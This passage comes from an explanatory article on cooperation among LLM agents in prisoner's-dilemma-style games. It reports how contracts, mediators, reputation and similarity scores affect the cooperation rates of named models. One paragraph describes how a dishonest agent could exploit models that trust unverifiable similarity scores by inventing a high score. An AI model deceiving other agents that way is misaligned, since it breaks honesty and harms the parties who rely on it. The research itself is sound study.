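| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked best, but not for every model. With mediators, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87, while GPT-4o scored only 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate. Contracts could also benefit one player at another's expense. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude scored 0.56.

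Cooperation was much weaker when partners changed, even though reputation can in theory support full cooperation in these games. Extra information about earlier partners weakened cooperation further. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts were easier for the models because they spell out the new incentives, whereas a record of past behavior has to be interpreted.

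The models even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, which is discouraging for an agent that hopes to overcome distrust by behaving well. However, players lacked a record only in the first round, so the drop may partly reflect what happened to the agents after that round.

*CoopEval*'s agents do not haggle over a price, and none were warned that their partners were likely to lie. Tewolde says work on how these arrangements perform against deceptive opponents is still under way.

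The results should carry over best to cases where the buyer fears that the seller will default. Everyone in these games can see whether a player cooperated, just as a buyer can see whether the rice arrived. A contract could make the seller pay for not shipping, as long as someone other than the seller enforces it. Nobody else can observe the seller's reservation price, so a contract cannot directly punish a lie about it. The buyer and seller could report their prices confidentially to a mediator, but Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem limits what any mediator can achieve without a subsidy.

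### Similarity between agents

Two agents that run on the same model may have a reason to cooperate without a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose both agents are about to defect, and let b be the chance that if one switches to cooperation, the other does too. Switching then earns 2b points on average, compared with 1 for defecting, so switching is better if b is above one half. This reasoning is controversial, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

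In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, GPT-4o chose largely at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% but never at 100%.

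Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated when the similarity score was high, even when the researchers said that it compared random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, though they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A dishonest agent could exploit this by inventing a high score. Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on similarity scores that an agent can't verify.

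When the models judged their own similarity, they could overestimate it. On a set of very difficult exam questions, they rated themselves as highly similar after seeing each other's answers and reasoning, even though those answers often differed.

When the researchers calculated the scores from answers to moral or personality questions, the agents captured about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. Kundu and colleagues rank this just above the mediators in *CoopEval*, but they appear to compare their own prisoner's dilemma result with *CoopEval*'s average over four games. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma alone, mediators captured 83% and repetition 77%, though with a different set of models.

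None of these games involved bargaining or a partner that the agent had reason to distrust. In a sale, similarity could increase distrust, since a buyer that bluffs about its own limit should expect a similar seller to bluff too. Similarity would support the seller's claim only if the buyer knew that it would be honest in the seller's place and that the seller's prompt hadn't made the seller behave differently.
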